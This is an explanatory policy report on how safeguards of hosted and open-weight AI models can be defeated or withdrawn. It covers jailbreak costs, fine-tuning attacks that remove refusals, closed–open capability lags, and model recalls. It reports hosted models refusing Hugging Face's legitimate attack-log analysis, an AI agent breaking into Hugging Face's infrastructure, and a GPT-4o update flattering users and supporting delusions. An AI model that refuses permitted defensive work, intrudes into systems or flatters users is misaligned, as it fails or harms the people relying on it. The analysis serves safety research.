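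Hardware costs narrow the price gap between defeating hosted and open safeguards. AsiaOne places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion weights. If each weight takes up half a byte, the weights fill 1,500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 19 chips, and the model needs perhaps 24 with working space. At $3 per chip an hour, 24 chips cost $1,728 a day, which is more than the daily cost of the hosted jailbreak. A model with 70 billion weights, stored the same way, fits on one chip.

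The table assumes an attacker who uses the model for two hours a day and, if it is hosted, pays $30 a day in fees.

| Route | Getting in, per day | Running the model, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 jailbreak, patched after 14 days | $1,000 | $30 | $1,030 |
| The same jailbreak, kept secret for a year | $38 | $30 | $68 |
| $58 jailbreak of a weakly defended model, patched after 14 days | $4 | $30 | $34 |
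| Altered open model, 70 billion weights | $1.37 | $6 | about $7 |
| Altered open model, 3 trillion weights | $1.37 | $144 | about $145 |

Providers lose most of the advantage of patching when attackers keep a jailbreak secret. An attacker who keeps the expensive jailbreak secret for a year pays less than half as much per day as someone who rents enough chips for the largest open model. The Cognitive Revolution's account of the interview compares such jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers can hoard because the maker doesn't yet know about them.

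Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers often have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If a researcher finds a jailbreak and does not report it, an attacker who finds it independently can still use it.

Patching also achieves little when new jailbreaks are cheap to find. If xAI patched a $58 jailbreak after one day instead of 14, the attacker would pay $58 a day for new ones instead of $4, which would still be far less than the cost of running the largest open model. A provider in that position has to make jailbreaks harder to find before fast patches help much, as the formula L / (S + L) also implies.

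The answer changes again if the hosted model is much more capable. At these prices, the well-defended hosted model costs about seven times as much per day as the largest open one, so for a criminal who wants to break into companies, it is the better buy only if it produces more than seven times as many successful break-ins per day. To beat the small open model, it would have to produce about 140 times as many. That is possible, because a small model may fail completely at a task the best hosted model can do. If no open model can do the job, the attacker has to pay the hosted price or give up.

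Cost per day is a poor measure for short projects, because someone who needs help for one afternoon still pays the full $14,000 for the jailbreak, no matter how soon the provider patches it.

Attackers can also turn to models with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable 5. Gleave expects that if every American provider matched the best safeguards, most of the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

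### Fine-tuning a model on its maker's servers

An attacker who fine-tunes a hosted model through an API can change its behaviour without ever having the weights and without paying for hardware.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning in February 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested an open-weight DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters for comparison. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and none scored above 6% on StrongREJECT, a scale that rates harmful answers. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and refused very little.

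The three hosts controlled the training data, but the team still defeated their safeguards. Google did not block harmful data before training. OpenAI and Anthropic screened the data, and Anthropic's screening stopped one dataset that had passed OpenAI's, but the team got past both with only 100 harmful examples among 5,000.

Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks, and concluded that the companies were barely trying to defend the models they let customers fine-tune. But they expected more sophisticated attacks to get past such a filter, and knew of no method that would guarantee safety.

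One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% for harm, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse, a problem also seen in *TamperBench*. The team therefore read samples from the attack it reported and found that the answers were typically detailed.

Since those tests, Anthropic (in May 2025) and OpenAI (in July 2025) have added layers of filtering to their main products. The same filters would make fine-tuning attacks harder if the companies also ran them on customers' fine-tuned models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 tests that would show whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute's report, which covers models released up to October 2025, still lists fine-tuning APIs among the kinds of access that can add hard-to-fix weaknesses.

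The host can still delete an altered model once it discovers the misuse, and the attacker then has to start again.

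## gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and the months between closed and open models

An attacker has a reason to put resources into jailbreaking a well-defended hosted model only while no open model can do the same job. How long patching protects the public therefore depends partly on how soon an open model of similar ability appears. The company releasing that model has one chance to weigh the danger, before it publishes the weights.

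### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, then measured how dangerous they were. It also counted refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. It also considers whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

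*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing but cannot build such a model from scratch. OpenAI played this attacker, using its best training methods. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

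The biology copy improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it could search the web. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared it with o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below High. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. The two were about equal on average across four outside tests by SecureBio.

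The hacking copy hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals didn't help there. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live network.

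OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either subject. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned copy was generally the strongest open model, but OpenAI had not fine-tuned the others in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

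This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it measures what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist. OpenAI also acknowledged that its training dataset was small and its tools fairly simple. An attacker might get further by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

### How risk can rise in small steps

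If companies consider only how much danger each new model adds to existing ones, they can find every release acceptable even as the total danger grows. Suppose a rule lets them release any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher without any company breaking the rule.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* itself raises this objection and recommends that publishers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's first question addresses absolute risk, because the High threshold stays the same whatever competitors release. But the threshold applies only to OpenAI. Once another company publishes a model above it, a publisher that considers only added risk can argue that a second such model adds little.

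Open models advanced quickly after gpt-oss. Within a year, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The simulations differ from OpenAI's, so the two results don't give an exact rate of progress, but a publisher who used Kimi K3 as the baseline in July 2026 would have had a far more dangerous baseline than OpenAI did.

### Four to seven months

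The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag between closed and open models by finding the older closed model closest to a new open model in hacking ability, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

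The strongest open model in that comparison was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released on 16 June 2026. The institute tested it on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and on long attacks against simulated networks. In the US, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several benchmarks into one scale for hacking and another for overall ability.

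| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| British short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| British short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| British simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| American hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
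| American overall scale | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of task. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps. The institute treats that result as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks to test on. On the main network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 and fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the best models at hacking. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched GLM-5.2 in software, science and mathematics, but scored an estimated 32% on a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 39% for GLM-5.2.

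It isn't clear whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking or in general ability. The American figures suggest they are closer in hacking, but the research group Epoch AI found the reverse, with an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind in hacking.

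A lag of a few months can also coincide with a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, scored 57%. The institute put GLM-5.2 four months behind because it matched a model from just before Mythos Preview's jump in ability, and warned that this estimate did not predict how soon an open model would make the same jump.

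Kimi K3 has the same problem. In joint testing, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Those models achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution on the target, on about half the tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The joint estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the estimates for other models because it rested on this one benchmark.

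Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that the open model GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself, a little over five months after Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. It did so even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its ability to write exploits, as Maier describes. That reduction may still have made some attacks harder.

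All these comparisons use closed models with most of their outer safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare ability. But ordinary criminals can't use those versions, and Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public. For someone who can't jailbreak a well-defended hosted model, a new open model may be the best hacking tool available on the day it comes out.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

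The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added public jailbreaks. It never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits step by step without stating a malicious purpose. Its refusals therefore seem to depend mainly on how a request is worded, and a hacker can leave out the purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

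Because tampering is so cheap, even a perfect score would not have made GLM-5.2 a safe substitute for a monitored model.

### The adaptation buffer

Some writers on AI policy call the time between a new ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and the UK AI Security Institute calls it "preparation time". People with access to the best closed models can use this time to fix weaknesses before most attackers have equally strong tools.

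The buffer before an equally capable open model arrives limits what patching can achieve. Suppose a provider patches quickly enough that an attacker has a working jailbreak only 22% of the time, and the open model arrives after five months. Over the first year, the attacker can use the capability for 22% of the first five months and all of the remaining seven, or about 68% of the time. Perfect API safeguards would lower that only to 58%. With the original safeguards and a ten-month buffer, it would be 35%.

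Each time a provider releases a better model, a new buffer starts before open models catch up. The provider's safeguards therefore protect the last few months of progress, while older abilities become available in open models it doesn't control. Providers may be able to lengthen the buffer a little by stopping competitors from training on their models' answers, though nobody has measured how much this training shortens it.

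A publisher can also lengthen the gap between closed and open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is short compared with how long software fixes take to reach users.

#### Five months in cybersecurity

Defenders can find many flaws in five months. The companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, an early user that makes the Firefox browser, fixed as many flaws in 30 days as it would normally fix in 14 months.

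A fix protects people only after they install it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between the publication of a Firefox fix and the release containing it. For business software, the gap is often weeks or months. In the meantime, an attacker can study the published fix to work out the flaw.

Open models can now do that work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry report that GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. A Russian summary, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), says each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. At the 19-day median, an attack built in two days would work for another 17 days.

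According to the summary, Mozilla fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, and a similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 was spent on it. The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the buffer, because a browser maker can go through several rounds of repair in five months, while a hospital with old equipment may not finish one.

The damage that follows when the buffer ends is harder to estimate. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm, but a wave of critical flaws followed in October 2026. Lambert still largely stands by the argument, but is nervous about it and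 no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. The evidence is ambiguous because a rise in reported flaws can mean that attackers are succeeding or that defenders are finally finding old problems.

#### Five months in biology

Human bodies can't be patched like software. In five months, a government could tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders or buy protective equipment, but new vaccines take longer. Even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines were first authorised in Britain almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and their developers knew which virus they were targeting.

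The British lag estimates cover only hacking, and the institute warns against applying them to other subjects. The gpt-oss tests give a rough idea of the lag in biology. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and four months later its specially trained copy of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. The copy did worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests, so the true lag was probably longer. If the lag in biology is anywhere near the lag in hacking, there is too little time to develop most medical defences after a dangerous ability appears. Governments would have to build them beforehand, and OpenAI's paper calls for broader investment in technologies that make society more resilient.

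Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models therefore matters more in biology than in hacking, because defenders need more time. Discouragingly, though, OpenAI roughly halved the share of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, and the model did no worse on biology tests than a similar model trained with the full amount.

### When the hosted models refused to help

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, which had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal hacking test.

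*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the response. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions and identify the stolen credentials. It first tried leading hosted models from providers it did not name, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis.

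Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, saw the episode as a reversal of the usual view that open models are dangerous and closed ones are safe. A closed model had carried out the attack, and other closed models had failed to help the defenders. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng adds that Hugging Face never had to send its logs or credentials to an outside company.

Readjusting one filter would not solve the problem, because people who investigate an attack have to show a model the same material that an attacker would, and a filter that looks only at the material can't tell them apart. Patches that make filters stricter can make this worse, since an attacker may get around the filter while an honest investigator in a hurry probably won't try. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse, the same behavior that SaferAI counted against it.

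Open models have other advantages for defenders. AISI points out that a provider can't change or retire a model that people run themselves, whereas users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lower prices help small organisations test their own networks, but they also help criminals.

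Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Papadatos thinks developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

The incident is strong evidence that defenders need a model that they can run privately and that will handle attack material, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one. Commey suggests giving approved organisations a model to keep on their own machines without publishing it, or having hosts offer an emergency mode for identified responders. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model in reserve. But an approval scheme helps only organisations approved before the attack, and it is likely to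 leave out small ones.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey argues more generally that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state intelligence service might steal the weights, copy a hosted model's answers or build its own model. If it can do so faster than ordinary defenders can find a substitute, withholding the model may delay the defenders more than it delays the intelligence service.

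In Commey's model, each group has a constant rate λ at which its members obtain a substitute. After t years, a share e^(−λt) of them still has none. If the model is worth q to someone who can use it, releasing it at the start adds, by year t, an average of

q × e^(−λt)

The table uses the rates from Commey's main example, with t set to one year and q set to 1 for everyone. The rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The rate for opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, is close to zero because they rarely have another route.

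| Group | Would have a substitute after a year anyway | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 1.00 |

Releasing a model's weights helps defenders more than it helps the most dangerous attackers, which supports openness, but it helps opportunists most. Whether release is wise therefore depends largely on how much harm an unskilled person could do with the model and how much protection each defender would produce with it. Publishing a model may be worthwhile if it helps only experts, but probably not if it lets an amateur shut down a hospital.

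The example also treats each person's search for a substitute as independent of everyone else's. A comparable open release breaks that assumption because it gives all three groups a substitute at once. If one arrives after five months, about 33% of the sophisticated attackers and 25% of the defenders will already have a substitute. Withholding the first model will have delayed almost all the opportunists, but only by five months.

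Commey compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, hosting in 18.3% and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they shift with the range of assumptions. With a wider range, hosting was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

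Published safeguards do well partly because Commey's main example assumes they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That seems high for hacking and biology, since someone who can't remove a model's refusals can often download a copy with them already removed. If the safeguards deter fewer people, publishing looks worse and the head start or hosting looks better.

A head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders finish this work and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance of success for a typical defender is

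μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. In Commey's main example μ is 2.5, so defenders take an average of just under five months. With a head start of five months, the chance is about 55%. Doubling the head start to ten months raises it to 68%, but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 77%.

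## Recalling GPT-4o, LLaMA and Gemma

A company that withholds a model's weights can withdraw the model later. Companies have also tried to withdraw models whose weights others already had, with much less success.

| Model | Who had the weights | What the company did | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Approved researchers, then anyone | Meta sent takedown requests in March 2023 | Copies on file-sharing networks |
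| WizardLM-2 | Anyone | Microsoft deleted it within hours in April 2024 | Re-uploaded copies |
| Update to GPT-4o | OpenAI | OpenAI restored the earlier version in April 2025 | Nothing |
| Gemma | Anyone | Google removed it from one website in October 2025 | The API and the weights |
| Altered GLM-5.3 | Anyone | Hugging Face removed one version in October 2026 | Similar versions |

### The rollback of GPT-4o

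On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users soon complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions.

OpenAI watched complaints and its usage data over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery but did not remove its cause. On Monday it began switching everyone back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). None of ChatGPT's 500 million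 weekly users at the time had to install anything.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests before launch, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, as would be expected if it flattered them. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, relying on the favourable measurements, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements are good.

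The flaw was easy to find because it affected ordinary conversations and people complained about it in public. A secret jailbreak could have lasted much longer. The rollback also couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. But if OpenAI had released the same update as downloadable weights, it would have discovered the problem three days after release, too late to stop people from copying it.

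### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. After users protested, it restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to another model, and preferred GPT-4o for tasks such as generating creative ideas.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, but kept it in the API. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On a service with 100 million daily users, that would still be 100,000 people. Some had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for pleasing people even after the rollback. Shortly before the second removal, some users were trying to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o,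 some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it retires. The campaigner did not ask for the training data or methods, and argued that OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model. Publishing the weights would let users keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw it. OpenAI had to correct the model's people-pleasing in April 2025, and many of its fans like that trait.

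A host's control over its models therefore has a drawback for people who rely on them, which can also make the host reluctant to act. OpenAI reversed its first removal of GPT-4o under pressure from customers, and it might face similar pressure if it withdrew a popular model for safety reasons. In November 2026 it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, launched only that July, and users complained that the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

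### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Meta offered LLaMA, the ancestor of its later open-weight models, on 24 February 2023. It planned to grant researchers access case by case, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. A week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

The link was to a torrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others. No central website stores the file, so no single company can delete it. People also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. Meta considered one copy an unauthorized distribution and a copyright infringement, according to a GitHub notice quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. That copy went offline, but CyberScoop found the model easy to download through several torrents. Someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to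 LLaMA's official GitHub page.

Meta did not deny the leak and defended its decision to share the model with researchers. The arrangement was similar to the proposal, made after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, to let approved defenders keep a powerful model on their own machines. The risk grows with the number of people who have a copy. If each of 1,000 recipients independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be

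1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Microsoft had less time to react than Meta and acted faster. Its researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic language, they said in a statement reproduced by Android Authority. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

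Microsoft had also given up most of its legal control by releasing WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and redistribute the model. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, kept offering it and had another company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for the model it was based on. It did slightly worse on 50 deliberate attacks, failing two that the other model passed.

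That result suggests the copies did little harm, at least through toxic language. It also shows that outsiders can sometimes check an open model after it has been withdrawn. But if Vijil had found a serious problem, Microsoft could not have fixed it for people who already had the model. One re-uploaded version, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in mid-2026, more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original, and had 9,808 downloads in a month.

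### Gemma and the senator

In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. The model had described misconduct during a 1987 election campaign and linked to news stories as support. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) quotes Blackburn's reply that no such accusation or stories existed, that the campaign was in 1998, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

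On 31 October Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said that Gemma was for developers, and that non-developers had been using it there to look up facts. VentureBeat reported that Gemma remained available through the API.

Blackburn (2025) was not satisfied and pointed out in a second letter, dated 19 November, that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of apps and tools. Removing the model from AI Studio did not affect those copies. Blackburn also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but this is probably the number of downloads, and one person can download a model many times.

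The removal achieved Google's stated aim of stopping people without technical skills from asking Gemma questions on that site. Google was not trying to recall the model, and an attempt to do so would have reached few of the existing copies.

Senator Blackburn also noted that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent such errors and had chosen not to in Gemma. One question can't prove this, because Gemini is a different and more capable model and may invent other things. But if Gemini did invent an allegation, Google could correct the error for all Gemini users.

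By April 2026, Google was offering a new generation, Gemma 4, in AI Studio. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to The Next Web (2026). Google can't make the people who built those variants switch to a newer, better model.

### Altered models on Hugging Face

Sites that distribute models can also remove versions made by other people. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had removed its refusals and advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same maker still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with most refusals removed. It refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the maker's own tests, and users had to accept some conditions before downloading it.

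Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but they do not forbid models that will answer anything and have no stated criminal purpose. A maker may therefore be able to keep a model online by describing it differently, though Hugging Face did not explain why it removed this one and left up others that also advertised offensive hacking.

In July the site had more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days, or roughly 3,700 per model. The rate of new ones rose from 75 a month in July 2025 to 822 a month in April 2026. The labels come from the makers, and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the figures don't show how many people use the models or what for.

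Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, also reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Hugging Face has reason to value models that rarely refuse, because it used one to investigate the attack on its systems in July.

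### What removal still achieves

Removing a model from its main distributor makes it harder to find. Many people who would click a download button won't search for a torrent or work out which re-uploaded copy to trust. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

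How much removal helps depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would download an altered model, and 900 of them would give up if the main site removed it. If everyone would do the same amount of harm, removal prevents 90% of it. If each of the 100 determined users would do 50 times as much harm as a casual user, it prevents only about 15%:

900 / (900 + 100 × 50) ≈ 15%

Removing a model can also disrupt software that downloads it. The Hugging Face page for the copy of WizardLM-2 includes code that downloads the model by name. If Hugging Face deleted the page, that code would stop working for anyone without a saved copy, and they would have to find the model elsewhere and change their programs.

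Businesses have more to lose than anonymous users. A company that sold a product built on the leaked LLaMA weights would have risked a lawsuit from Meta, whose licence covered only research. The legal risk is much lower when the original licence allowed commercial use. OctoAI, for example, openly offered WizardLM-2. A company using a withdrawn model may also get no further versions or technical help from its maker, and has to do its own safety testing. These drawbacks may persuade a careful business to switch, but they are unlikely to deter someone who wants an unrestricted model.

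### Stolen weights

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the provider can't patch the stolen copy. The thief might not need to remove the model's refusal training, because companies also keep versions without it for research and testing.

The damage from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them. A state intelligence service might keep them secret, which would limit the number of users but also make the theft harder to discover. If the thief published them, the hosted model would in effect become an open-weight model, without the tests a careful publisher runs before release.

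Security matters most while a model is ahead of the open models. After that, a theft gives attackers less because they can already download something similar. If a company had a hypothetical 5% chance each year of losing a model's weights, the chance of a theft would be about 14% over three years but only about 2% over a five-month lead. The real risk is probably highest for the newest and most valuable models, so the five-month figure could be too low.

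No theft or leak of a leading hosted model's weights became public in 2025 or 2026. This is only moderately reassuring, since a company may not notice a theft or may keep it secret. Attackers can also copy a model's answers instead of stealing its weights, as companies did with Claude through thousands of accounts.

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 posed a different risk. Anyone can download the public models there, but an intruder could secretly replace one with an altered version that thousands of people would install. Publishers of open weights therefore also need good security, to protect the copies that people have yet to download. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

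### Old safeguards and new attacks

Attackers keep learning after a model's release, as Davies saw at the UK AI Security Institute, so fixed safeguards fall further behind each year. In the 2025 study of online forums, the jailbreak detector that was not updated missed more jailbreaks over time.

Jailbreaks accumulate when nobody can patch the model. If attackers find one a month, all 24 will still work after two years.

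*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a jailbreak for a hosted model loses value when used, because the provider can then discover and patch it more easily. An attacker may therefore save a good one for a more capable model. Someone with a jailbreak for downloaded weights can use and share it freely, because the provider can't patch copies that people already have.

Failure First's *What does a four-year-old DAN prompt tell us about AI safety regulation* reports testing eight models against 64 attack scenarios from a four-year period. The models generally resisted older techniques better than newer ones, as one would expect if developers train each new model against known attacks, although 64 scenarios are too few to measure how quickly safeguards become outdated. But new models don't always benefit from what people learned about old ones. The public jailbreak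 that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been made for the previous version.

Old safeguards are probably a bigger problem for businesses than for the public. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will usually choose the most capable open model, so an unpatched model from 2024 adds little danger. But someone targeting a company's customer-service system has to attack whatever model the company installed. If that is an old Gemma variant, newer attacks may work on it even though they fail on newer models. The company can add a current filter or replace the model, but it has to know about the problem and do the work itself.

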